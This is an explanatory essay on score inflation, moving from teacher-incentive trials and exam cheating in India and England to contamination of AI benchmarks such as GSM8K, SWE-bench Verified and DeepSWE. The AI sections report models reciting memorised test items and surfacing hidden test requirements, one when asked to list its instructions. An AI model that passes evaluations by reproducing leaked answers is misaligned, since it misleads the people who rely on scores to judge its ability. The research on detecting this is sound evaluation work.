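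Glewwe and colleagues suggested another explanation, that answering technique could also have helped in the unrewarded subjects because some of the questions were multiple-choice. But gains were similar on other question types in mathematics and language, so technique is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

As in Kenya, teachers in the bonus schools were absent as often as those in other schools, and classroom observers saw no difference in how they taught. But in interviews, 64 per cent of teachers in the bonus schools said they had done something special to prepare pupils for the final tests, compared with 32 per cent in the other schools. They were also more likely to mention practice tests (30 per cent against 14) and extra classes outside school hours (16 per cent against 5).

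The Kenyan teachers' claims about homework are a reason to treat such answers with caution. Muralidharan and Sundararaman replied that pupils tended to improve more when their teachers reported these activities. The relationship was clear for extra classes but not significant for homework. Observers who visited during school hours, and mostly before the final weeks of the year, would have missed both the extra classes and much of the practice testing.

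### Why the results differed

Muralidharan and Sundararaman stress that Indian teachers had a lot of room to increase their effort. A national study had found that a quarter of teachers were absent on any given day and that fewer than half were teaching.

Suppose, for example, that an hour of good teaching adds one unit of learning and an hour of drilling adds half a unit. A diligent teacher gives 20 hours of good teaching. If a bonus leads this teacher to spend five of those hours drilling instead, learning falls from 20 units to 17.5. A less active teacher gives only eight hours of good teaching. If the bonus leads this teacher to work 14 hours, split equally between good teaching and drilling, learning rises from 8 units to 10.5, even though good teaching falls by an hour.

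This may be why neither trial found measurable harm. But Kenyan teachers also had time to spare. They were absent from school almost as often as Indian teachers, and those who came were often drinking tea in the staff room when lessons began. So spare effort cannot explain much of the difference between the two trials. A lack of it may help explain why two American trials of performance pay, in New York and Tennessee, found no effect on learning, though much else was different there too.

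The difference between the tests is a more likely explanation. The Kenyan prizes depended on government exams modelled closely on the national school-leaving exam, whose multiple-choice format teachers knew well. In Andhra Pradesh, a specialist firm wrote tests with unfamiliar questions, and fewer than half the questions on any test were multiple-choice. Indian teachers therefore had less to gain from drilling students in a particular format.

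The design of the bonus also mattered. Kenyan schools got more pupils to sit the exams, which considerably improved their chances of a prize. In Andhra Pradesh, teachers had to earn most of the reward through better scores. Their bonus also rose with each additional point, while a Kenyan school that just missed a prize received nothing. About half the Kenyan schools won, so a teacher there could expect about 15 per cent of a month's salary a year, compared with roughly a third in India.

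The Kenyan prizes went to whole schools, which may have weakened each teacher's incentive. In Andhra Pradesh, individual bonuses raised scores by 0.28 SD after two years and shared bonuses raised them by 0.15 SD, although the difference between the two was only marginally significant. The shared bonuses had about the same effect as the Kenyan prizes had on government exam scores.

Both sets of results cover two years of rewards, but teachers' expectations differed. The Kenyan scheme was meant to last one year, so teachers had little reason to work on learning whose benefits would come later. Indian teachers heard that their scheme would probably continue. The 2011 article has no results from after the bonuses stopped, so it cannot show whether the Indian gains lasted longer. Muralidharan and Sundararaman point out that the effects of almost all education programmes fade when the programmes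 end, so fading alone does not prove that the Kenyan gains were shallow.

Chance may also explain some of the difference between the Kenyan and Indian results. Glewwe and colleagues could not rule out a gain of 0.1 SD in Kenya, about as large as the Indian gain in science. The trials support the limited conclusion that bonuses can raise learning beyond the rewarded test, and are more likely to do so when the test is hard to drill for and the formula leaves teachers few other ways to earn the bonus.

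### Official scores in Madhya Pradesh

The Andhra Pradesh trial also depended on honest scores. Outside teams of five gave the tests in each school, checked pupils' identities and had the papers marked centrally the same day. The researchers still found two cases of cheating in the second year. A state that tests millions of children may not take such precautions.

Madhya Pradesh, another large Indian state, has tested pupils in its government schools every year since 2011. The programme, called Pratibha Parv, covers grades 1 to 8 in about 110,000 schools. Teachers supervise and mark the tests in their own schools. The results do not affect pupils' promotion or teachers' pay, but officials are supposed to use them to decide which schools and pupils need help.

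In *Myths of Official Measurement*, Singh and Berg (2024) compared the official results from January 2017 with an independent retest a month later. Outside staff supervised and marked the retest in 283 schools. Unlike most audit tests, it repeated questions from the official test, so the researchers could compare each pupil's answers to the same multiple-choice questions on both tests.

In mathematics, pupils answered 64 per cent of these questions correctly on the official test and 25 per cent on the retest. In Hindi, the figures were 72 and 38 per cent. The pupils had seen the questions a month before the retest, which should, if anything, have helped them. The gap was widest among the weakest pupils. In Hindi, it was just over 40 percentage points for the lowest tenth and under 15 for the highest tenth.

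Pupils might have scored lower on the retest because they tried less, or because they had forgotten what they crammed for the official test. To check this, Singh and Berg compared grades 7 and 8. In grade 8, the state required several versions of the question booklet, which makes copying harder, and sent the papers to another school for marking. The mathematics gap was about 54 points in grade 7 and half as large in grade 8. In Hindi, the gap was about 36 points without the precautions and 27 points smaller with them. Low effort and forgetting should have affected both grades about equally, so cheating probably explains most of the Hindi gap and at least half of the mathematics gap.

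Observers also watched the official test in 51 classrooms and saw copying in 50 of them. The teacher left the room for part of the test in 20 classrooms. Teachers commonly gave hints or helped pupils erase and correct wrong answers.

All of this happened without formal rewards, which fits Koretz's view that modest pressure is enough to inflate scores. One teacher told the researchers that a school reporting its pupils' true level would face "someone here from the administration with a stick". Schools faced no penalty for inflated scores. Between 2012–13 and 2016–17, the average official score rose from 57 to 69 out of 100, and the share of schools with failing grades fell from 21 to 3 per cent. In an independent survey, the share of third-graders in the state's government schools who could read a second-grade text rose only from 7 to 10 per cent over about the same period.

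The official scores were still useful for ranking schools. Schools that did well on the official test tended to do well on the retest, which had not been true of the 20 schools in Texas. Singh and Berg suspect that the rankings stayed useful because officials looked only at how high the scores were. If the state began to reward schools for their rank, teachers would have a reason to distort the rankings too.

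Preventing the cheating may be easier than changing these incentives. Singh (2020) described a randomised follow-up experiment in more than 2,400 schools in Andhra Pradesh, some using paper tests and others tablets. According to the Stockholm School of Economics, where Singh works, paper scores were 16 to 20 percentage points higher than scores on an independently supervised retest, while tablet scores closely matched the retest.

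## England: a separate test that checks exam grades

Outside researchers did most of the retests and comparisons described so far. In England, the exam regulator, Ofqual, pays for a second test every year and can use the results to change pupils' grades.

The grades come from GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16 in about ten subjects. *Might progress assessments hinder equitable progress?*, a study of English pupils, reports that around 40 per cent did not pass five or more, and that these pupils tended to move to vocational courses or jobs. Schools depend on the results too. The government has published league tables and inspected schools routinely since the early 1990s, according to FFT Education Datalab's *School accountability and fairness report* (2020). For years the main figure in the tables was the share of pupils with at least five GCSEs at grade C or above, so schools had the same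 reason as Chicago's to concentrate on pupils near a cut score.

England also has several exam boards, which compete for schools' business. The Department for Education (DfE) argued in *The Evidence Base for Proposed Reform of the Examination System* (2012) that schools looked for exams in which their pupils would get higher grades, and that this gave the boards an incentive to make their exams easier.

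### Rising grades before 2010

Between 1988 and 2011, the share of GCSE entries that earned at least a C rose from 36 to 72 per cent in English and from 31 to 67 per cent in mathematics. Other tests showed much less progress. Many schools gave pupils a baseline test called YELLIS before their GCSEs. DfE cites an analysis of 26 subjects in which pupils with the same YELLIS score did about half a GCSE grade better in 2005 than in 1996. England's scores on PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, did not change significantly between 2006 and 2009, while the share of pupils with at least a C in English and mathematics rose by 8 per cent.

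The DfE was arguing for new exams, but its evidence was mixed. The mathematics scores of England's 14-year-olds on TIMSS, the other large international test, rose significantly, from 496 in 1999 to 513 in 2007.

In 2008 researchers also gave pupils mathematics questions from 1976 and 1977, repeating an old test as Koretz, Linn and colleagues had done in 1990. Tes' *Hit and myth* reports that 13- and 14-year-olds did about as well as their predecessors, although the share of 16-year-olds with a grade C or its equivalent had risen from 22 per cent in the early 1980s to 57 per cent. Full Fact's *Are today's pupils worse at maths than those of the 1970s?* reports that the share who did not reach the test's lowest level rose from 7 per cent in 1976 to 15 per cent in 2008–09. The pupils tested were two years younger than GCSE candidates, so the retest could not detect any improvement in the last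 two years of the course.

Grades can rise faster than learning for two reasons. Teachers may prepare pupils for a particular exam, which is score inflation, or examiners may require less for the same grade. Ofqual's *An investigation into the 'Sawtooth Effect' in GCSE and AS/A level assessments* (2016) describes how the second can happen unintentionally. Examiners who are unsure which of two grade boundaries to choose tend to pick the lower one, and the next year's examiners start from that boundary. The comparisons with YELLIS and PISA cannot separate the two causes.

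### Holding grade shares steady

Since 2010, exam boards have had to keep grades in line with a statistical prediction, a policy called comparable outcomes. The prediction for GCSEs comes from tests pupils take at age 11. Suppose 60 per cent of one year group earned at least a C in history. If the next year group did equally well at 11, the boards set the grade boundaries so that about 60 per cent earn at least a C again, however many marks that takes. In large subjects, a board could normally depart from the prediction by no more than one percentage point. Cambridge Assessment's *Comparable Outcomes* notes that the calculation leaves out private and selective schools and pupils without results from age 11, so it typically covers only about 80 per cent of candidates.

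The policy stops grades from drifting upwards, whether the cause is lenient examiners or better test preparation. But if teaching improves and pupils learn more between 11 and 16 than earlier year groups did, the boards will raise the boundaries then too, and grades won't show the improvement.

### The fall and recovery after a reform

Comparable outcomes also protects the first pupils to take a new exam. Scores usually fall when an exam changes, as they did in the American district retested in 1990, and then recover as teachers and pupils get used to the new one. This is called the sawtooth effect. The English policy lowers the grade boundaries to offset the drop in scores, so that grades don't fall too.

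This allowed Ofqual to measure the recovery from the boundaries themselves. If the share of pupils with each grade stays the same but the boundary rises, pupils must be earning more marks. The study, which Cuff, Meadows and Black published in a journal version in 2019, followed more than 450 GCSE units (separately marked parts of a course) from their introduction in 2011 until 2015, and over 1,100 units of AS and A levels, the exams for older pupils. Ofqual then estimated how many more pupils would have reached each grade if the boundaries had stayed where they were the year before:

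| GCSE grade | 2011 to 2012 | 2012 to 2013 | 2013 to 2014 | 2014 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.9 | +1.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| C | +4.2 | +2.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| F | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The share of pupils who would have earned a C was about 6.5 percentage points higher in the third year of the new exams than in the first, and after that the gains stopped. Ofqual concluded that teachers and pupils take roughly three years to get used to a new exam.

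A grade boundary can also rise because the exam was easier. To check this, examiners in four subject areas ranked pupils' papers from different years by quality, three at a time, and their judgements mostly followed the same pattern as the boundaries. However, the figures are averages from simulated marks, and the boundaries in some subjects fell. The study could not measure the initial drop, because the exam boards set grades differently before the reform.

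The first GCSEs seem to have gone through the same process. According to figures cited by Ofqual, the share of pupils with at least a C in English rose by about three percentage points a year from 1988 to 1991, then levelled off until 1995. Familiarity with a new exam is less likely to explain the later rise from 56 per cent in 1998 to 72 per cent in 2011.

### The National Reference Test

Ofqual needed an unchanging test to find out whether pupils were really improving. The National Reference Test began in 2017, when pupils first took the current GCSEs in English language and mathematics. These GCSEs are graded from 9 down to 1, with 4 roughly equivalent to the old C and 7 to the old A.

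In the latest round, held in February and March 2026, 6,757 pupils in 349 schools took the English test and 6,899 pupils in 350 schools took the mathematics test, a few months before their GCSEs (Burge and Benson, 2026, *National Reference Test results digest 2026*). Each pupil had one hour to complete one of eight booklets, assigned at random. Every question appears in two booklets, so the researchers can put all eight on one scale.

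The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), which runs the test, brings in its own administrators. It does not publish the live questions because it reuses them to compare pupils' results from year to year. Neither pupils nor schools receive individual results.

NFER turns the answers into grades in three steps:

1. In 2017, 70.7 per cent of pupils earned at least a 4 in GCSE mathematics. NFER found the level on the reference test that the same percentage of its 2017 sample had reached.
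2. Each year a statistical model estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every pupil together, using the repeated questions to keep the scale constant.
3. NFER then estimates the percentage of the new sample at or above the 2017 level. In 2026 this was 71.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 70.2 to 73.0.

The method fails if a repeated question becomes easier for reasons unrelated to mathematics or English, so NFER looks for questions whose results have changed differently from the rest. In 2026 it stopped using two English questions to link the years. Markers had applied a different standard to one, and events in the news may have influenced pupils' answers to the other.

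Estimated percentages of pupils at or above each grade, for selected years:

| Year | Mathematics, grade 4 | Mathematics, grade 7 | English, grade 4 | English, grade 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 70.7 | 19.9 | 69.9 | 16.8 |
| 2019 | 73.2 | 22.6 | 66.0 | 16.7 |
| 2020 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 68.3 | 18.4 |
| 2023 | 70.1 | 20.0 | 66.1 | 17.5 |
| 2025 | 70.8 | 22.2 | 66.9 | 18.3 |
| 2026 | 71.6 | 23.9 | 66.1 | 17.6 |

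### The grades change in 2026

In August 2026 Ofqual used the test to change the grades pupils received. Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026) explains that exam boards had to set lower boundaries for grades 5 to 9 in GCSE mathematics than they otherwise would have. This slightly increased the number of pupils with higher grades, according to Ofqual's *The 2026 National Reference Test* (2026).

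Ofqual made no adjustment in 2019, 2024 or 2025, although the grade 7 results in mathematics were significantly above 2017 in each of those years. FFT Education Datalab questioned the 2025 decision, pointing out that the reference test had shown an improvement at grade 5 and above while the share of pupils awarded those grades fell. Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, replied that it would act only on a "clear, strong and sustained trend" (Schools Week, *GCSEs 2025 top grades rise again but Ofqual hails continued stability*, 2025).

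The 2026 evidence is less clear than that phrase implies. About two thirds of the four-point rise since 2017 had already happened by 2019, and at the time Ofqual attributed that increase to pupils and teachers getting used to the new GCSE. Its questions are similar to those in the reference test, so practising for the GCSE helps with both. The rise since 2019 is 1.3 points, within the margin of error, and the 2026 figure is slightly below the 2020 figure. However, pupils in 2026 reported trying less hard on the test than pupils in 2017 did, so the real improvement could be larger than the estimate.

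In English, the share of pupils at grade 4 was significantly lower in 2026 than in 2017, and every estimate since 2022 has been between 65 and 67 per cent. But Ofqual saw no clear and sustained trend and did not adjust the grades. It is not obvious why Ofqual treated a rise in mathematics that resumed in 2024 as sustained, but not a fall in English that has lasted since 2022. One difference is that lower effort by pupils could explain part of the fall but none of the rise.

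### One test for incentives, another for tracking

*Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2012) gives a theoretical reason to use separate tests for tracking achievement and rewarding teachers. To track achievement, a test has to repeat questions and formats from year to year, and that repetition makes coaching worthwhile. An authority that rewards teachers for scores on such a test is therefore likely to get poor incentives and poor measurements. In the 2011 working-paper version, Barlevy and Neal read Campbell's law as a warning against using one measure for two purposes.

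Their model shows when a teacher will coach. Suppose an hour of good teaching adds one unit to what pupils know and one unit to their scores. An hour of coaching adds only *θ* units of knowledge, where *θ* is less than one, but it adds a further *μ* units to the score alone. Teachers who want higher scores will coach if:

*θ* + *μ* > 1

If *θ* is 0.3 and *μ* is 0.9, an hour of coaching raises knowledge by 0.3 units and the score by 1.2, which is more than an hour of teaching would add to the score. *μ* is larger when a test reuses more of its questions and formats. If new questions and formats reduce *μ* to 0.5, coaching raises the score by only 0.8 units, which is less than teaching would.

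Barlevy and Neal therefore propose an incentive test that is completely new each year. Its scores would not be comparable over time, but they would not need to be, because teachers would compete only on rank. The authority would compare each pupil with pupils elsewhere who started the year at the same level, and pay the teacher according to the share the pupil outscored. A second test with no stakes, given to random samples of schools, would track achievement. The scheme would not prevent cheating or give teachers a reason to develop abilities that neither test covers, such as curiosity.

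England has adopted about half of this proposal. The reference test is close to the proposed tracking test, and the "comparable outcomes" policy makes GCSE grades depend largely on how pupils rank within their year group. But the GCSE remains predictable. Boards write new questions each year, but the structure of the papers and parts of the mark schemes stay much the same, and teachers can have pupils practise on past papers.

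### Effort, sample size and preparation

Pupils have little reason to try on the reference test. Those who took it in 2026 reported trying less, preparing less and caring less about their results than pupils in 2017. Ofqual estimated the effect from the past relationship between reported effort and scores, and concluded that lower effort was not the main cause of the decline in English. That conclusion depends on pupils reporting their effort accurately. Putting check questions inside a high-stakes test, as was tried in New York, largely avoids the problem of low effort.

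The share of selected pupils who completed the test has also fallen, from 88 per cent in 2017 to 81–82 per cent in 2026. Most absences were for illness or other authorised reasons, but some pupils were in school and missed the session, and headteachers withdrew others. If the missing pupils are weaker than average, their growing share makes the results look better than they should.

The test samples nearly 7,000 pupils per subject, but pupils in the same school resemble one another, so the sample gives less information than 7,000 pupils chosen separately would. Given the published margins of error, NFER can call a change since 2017 statistically significant only if it reaches about 2.3 percentage points. An improvement of half a point a year would go undetected for more than four years. The sample is also far too small to show which schools have inflated results, and the test covers only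 two subjects.

There is no sign yet that schools are preparing for the test, and an individual school would gain almost nothing by doing so. If one of the 350 schools coached its pupils and raised its share at grade 7 by 20 points, the national estimate would rise by less than 0.06 points, and every school in England would share the benefit. Ordinary GCSE preparation is a greater risk. Pupils who have practised the same style of question all year will do better on both the GCSE and the reference test. NFER's checks for unusual questions would not detect this, because most of the questions would become easier at the same time.

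## AI benchmarks retested with new questions

England keeps the questions of its reference test secret, but most AI benchmarks are public. A typical benchmark has a few hundred or a few thousand questions with their correct answers, and a program that calculates the percentage a model answers correctly. Developers publish these percentages when they release a model, since high scores help to sell it. A large language model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it copied from the internet, where people post benchmark questions and solutions. Researchers call it contamination when a benchmark's questions or answers, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer instead of working it out. Developers try to prevent this by deleting training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark, but such filters miss paraphrases.

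A newly written set of similar questions can serve as an audit test, provided it covers the same domain and no model has trained on it. The main problem is that, as with New York's check questions, a lower score may only mean that the new questions are harder. School researchers mostly avoided this problem by comparing gains, but retests of AI models usually compare one model's scores on old and new questions at a single point in time. Researchers therefore need other evidence of difficulty, such as the results of people who try both sets or of models trained before either set was written.

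### Lower scores, same ranking

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers use to test whether an AI model can name the object in a picture. By 2019 they had used the same test pictures for almost a decade, trying many versions of their models and keeping the ones that scored best. Scores could therefore have risen without the models getting better at recognising other pictures.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images. They tried to match the original test's difficulty by repeating the procedure used to create it. They took photographs uploaded to the same website at around the same time, and paid workers on the same online platform to pick out the correctly labelled ones, following the original instructions.

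Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. With 10,000 images the margin of error is about one point, so chance cannot explain the drop. Either researchers had fitted their models to the old images, or the new images were harder.

Recht and colleagues separated these by comparing older and newer models. If fitting had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. In fact, models with higher original scores tended to lose slightly less. The results lay close to a straight line:

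new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

By this formula, models that scored 70 and 80 on the old images would score 57.5 and 68.6 on the new ones, so the better model's lead would grow from 10 points to 11.1. The ranking hardly changed. AlexNet, one of the older models, came 64th on both sets. A similar experiment with CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller images, showed the same pattern, with drops of 3 to 15 points.

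The new images therefore seem to have been slightly harder. The researchers had copied the original procedure as closely as they could, but models still scored about 11 points lower on the new test. When the researchers kept only the easiest images they had collected, the scores almost exactly matched the original ones. Ten years of reported progress had been real, although someone who saw only the best model's results might have concluded that an eighth of its score was inflation.

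### A close copy of a mathematics benchmark

GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, is a set of school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. By June 2024 the top models were scoring over 95 per cent on it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems written to match GSM8K.

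They took more trouble over difficulty than most. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that needed a certain number of steps and wrote new ones that needed the same number. The researchers then discarded problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models find big numbers harder. They also checked the result in several ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing.
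- In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.
- Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed scored about the same on both sets. Models that old can solve few such problems, however, so a difference would have been hard to see.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse. The strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about equally well on both sets. Even the inflated scores mostly reflected real ability. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model more than 25 times its size.

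The strongest models might have avoided the gap because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because they could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, contamination does not always inflate scores, just as seeing a sum the day before a test does little for a pupil who can already do it.

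Memorised questions were only part of the cause. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K test, a rough sign of whether it had been trained on that text. Higher probabilities were only moderately associated with larger gaps between scores on the old and new questions. One of the models with the largest gaps did not assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers had rewarded it for correct steps in solving problems, which may have taught it GSM8K's lines of reasoning without the questions themselves. Gaps can also arise when developers train a model on similar problems or release whichever version happens to score best.

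GSM1k closely resembles GSM8K, which also limits what it can detect. In the American district retested in 1990, the parallel form of Test B did not reveal the inflation that other tests did, because it shared Test B's style. GSM1k could likewise fail to reveal inflation that comes from preparing for GSM8K's style. Its results make it unlikely that the strongest models' scores come from memorised answers, but they do not show how those models would do on the same arithmetic presented differently.

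### Familiar tasks in an unfamiliar form

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, replacing direct wording with indirect references to the same things. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, scored an average of 7.0 points lower on the reworded questions, and 19.8 points lower in law and ethics. The reworded questions required the same knowledge, but working out an indirect reference takes an extra step, so some of the drop would probably occur even in a model that had never seen MMLU.

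The best evidence on newer models concerns software. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model is given a description of each problem and the unfixed code, and succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

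One problem was contamination. OpenAI had a model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, over up to 15 turns. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the task. OpenAI compared this to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam.

The other reason was flawed marking. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16 per cent of the benchmark. Many of the hidden tests checked for details that the task description never mentioned. If no model could solve the faulty tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

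Contamination helps a model more when tests are faulty, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply a detail it could not have worked out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not specify. The model's reasoning included the approximate software version that had introduced the setting.

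OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Three months later, VentureBeat reported results from DeepSWE, a set of newly written tasks. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 70 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had scored 39 per cent on SWE-bench Pro but got zero on DeepSWE. VentureBeat took this as a sign that SWE-bench Pro had overstated some models' abilities.

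That conclusion goes too far, because DeepSWE's tasks are long and harder than those in SWE-bench Pro. A weak model can legitimately solve 39 per cent of one set and none of a harder one. DeepSWE is more useful for telling models apart. The leading models' scores were within 30 points of one another on SWE-bench Pro but spread over 70 points on DeepSWE. Many benchmarks no longer separate the top models well. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, in which the top models' scores were tightly bunched on 29.

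In October 2026 Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, a retest of DeepSWE. It makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, such as requiring lowercase file names, and adjusts the marking to match. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on two Chinese models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent.

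The altered tasks match the originals much more closely than DeepSWE matches SWE-bench Pro, since each keeps most of the original task. But an extra requirement can make a task harder for anyone, and without results from people, or from models older than DeepSWE, it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the added difficulty. With 89 tasks, the margin of error is several points, so the difference between the two models' drops means little. Both models kept about four fifths of their original scores.

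### What leaked answers are worth

Qin and colleagues also looked for direct evidence that models had memorised tests. They used four base models, which have been through only the first stage of training and continue whatever text they are given. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered.

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, often went on to write the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, it reproduced the spelling mistake "examble". The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote all of it, including any answer options and the official answer. By this standard, ERNIE had memorised 96 per cent of HumanEval and 80 per cent of GSM8K. For DeepSeek's base model, the figures were 9 per cent and 1 per cent.

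They then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong:

| Base model | Reported average | Leaked questions marked wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | −16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | −5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | −1.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The calculation assumes that a model would have failed every question it had memorised, so the last column shows the most that the detected leaks could have added to each score, not an estimate of how much worse the model would do on new questions. The calculation cuts ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91 to 17 per cent, whereas the worst-affected models in the GSM1k study lost 8 points on new problems. The method also misses leaked questions that a model does not recite, so a small figure does not prove that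 the training data were clean.

Test content can also enter at a later stage of training. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, is to write four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The instructions do not give the range of each voice, but when the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. When it was solving tasks normally, apparent hidden rules of this kind appeared in its output for 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge counted these cases, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

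*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested for memorisation by having models guess a missing answer option. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed correctly much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. This suggests that leading Western models have memorised some test material too, but it does not show how much that adds to their scores.

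### Benchmarks as an exam system

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks to a system of school exams. Scores act as qualifications, so developers have a reason to train models for the exam. The paper distinguishes "exam-oriented competence", the ability to give correct answers in a fixed format, from ability that carries over to unseen tasks. It argues that a benchmark score mixes the two, and that models with similar scores may deserve different amounts of trust.

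They looked for contamination without writing any new questions. Their method used 100 multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark and 12 models:

1. One copy of a model, the router, reads the question and passes on as much of it as possible. A second copy, the worker, answers using only what the router wrote. This gives the baseline score.
2. The same questions then go through between one and nine routers with instructions to delete useful information, reword the rest and add irrelevant material.
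3. The worker answers from the routers' combined output, again without seeing the original question.
4. The researchers subtract the baseline from the new score.

Damaging a question should make it harder to answer. If a model does better on damaged questions, Song and colleagues suspect that the fragments have triggered its memory of the benchmark. They measure a model's sensitivity to contamination by how often it beats its baseline, and by how much.

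Five of the 12 models beat their baselines with one damaging router, and ten did with eight routers. Qwen3-Next-80B beat its baseline in all nine settings, by up to 7 points, while DeepSeek-Chat did so in only one. Qwen3.5-35B had the largest gain, from 16 to 42 per cent.

Some of these figures look like technical failures. Qwen3.5-122B scored 39 per cent at baseline, zero with three to seven routers and 54 per cent with eight, but even guessing would have got some questions right. Qwen3.5-35B also scored zero in three settings. The general pattern still holds without these two models. Among the other ten, 87 answers changed from wrong to right with one damaging router and 107 from right to wrong. With nine routers, 116 changed from wrong to right and 89 from right to wrong.

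But there is another possible explanation besides memory. Each router may delete a different part of the question, so nine damaged copies can together contain most of the original. Song and colleagues anticipated this and argued that the effect should be small if the baseline router already passes on nearly everything, but their baseline scores make it doubtful that it does. Qwen3.5-35B's baseline score of 16 per cent is worse than guessing on four-option questions, which suggests that a lot went wrong before the worker answered. If so, more routers could help even a model that had never seen the benchmark.

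If extra routers raised scores just as much on newly written questions, contamination could not be the cause. Until somebody tests this, the method can give reason to suspect that a score is inflated but cannot measure by how much.

### Problems that were not in the training data

Another approach is to give models new problems without trying to match an old benchmark. This cannot measure inflation, but a high score is good evidence of ability, because the model cannot have memorised the answers.

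For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in 11 areas of theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Many specialists changed a calculation from one of their recent papers so that nobody could guess the new answer from the published one. The specialists aimed for the hardest problems they could devise, and the researchers did not discard problems just because AI could solve them.

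OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 with web access and 46 without it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. Other models did much worse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, solved 27 with web access and 25 without it.

One problem shows the difference between remembering a method and being able to use it. The problem was a published calculation about a five-dimensional spacetime, adapted to four dimensions. Astra solved it. With web access, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the published formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer, much as a pupil who has memorised the 3:4:5 triangle fails on any other right-angled triangle.

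Removing web access had little effect, which suggests that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Physicists need to know the literature, so this does not count as score inflation. Leaked answers would inflate scores, and Chandra and colleagues could not rule them out because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems. But several of Astra's answers that first looked wrong turned out to be right, and the experts had to correct their own solutions. A model repeating leaked answers would have repeated the experts' mistakes. Each model attempted the problems only once with the web and once without, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance. The problems also called for known techniques and had definite answers, which leaves out much of what physicists do, such as deciding which questions to ask.

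The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, so AI systems can practise on past papers, as contestants do, but still have to solve problems they have not seen. AFP (2026) reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had achieved perfect scores that July. According to NDTV, only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same, which shows how hard the problems were.

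METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, so it can compare results from old and new tasks that aren't equally hard. It estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that this length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, mostly in software. If models had made their earlier progress mainly by memorising answers, that progress should have disappeared on the new tasks.

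### Old and new scores compared

The differences below are in percentage points. They include any difference in difficulty between the old and new questions, so they are not all inflation.

| Retest | Model | Public score | New-question score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, rebuilt with slightly harder images | Best model in 2019 | 82.9 | 72.2 | −10.7 |
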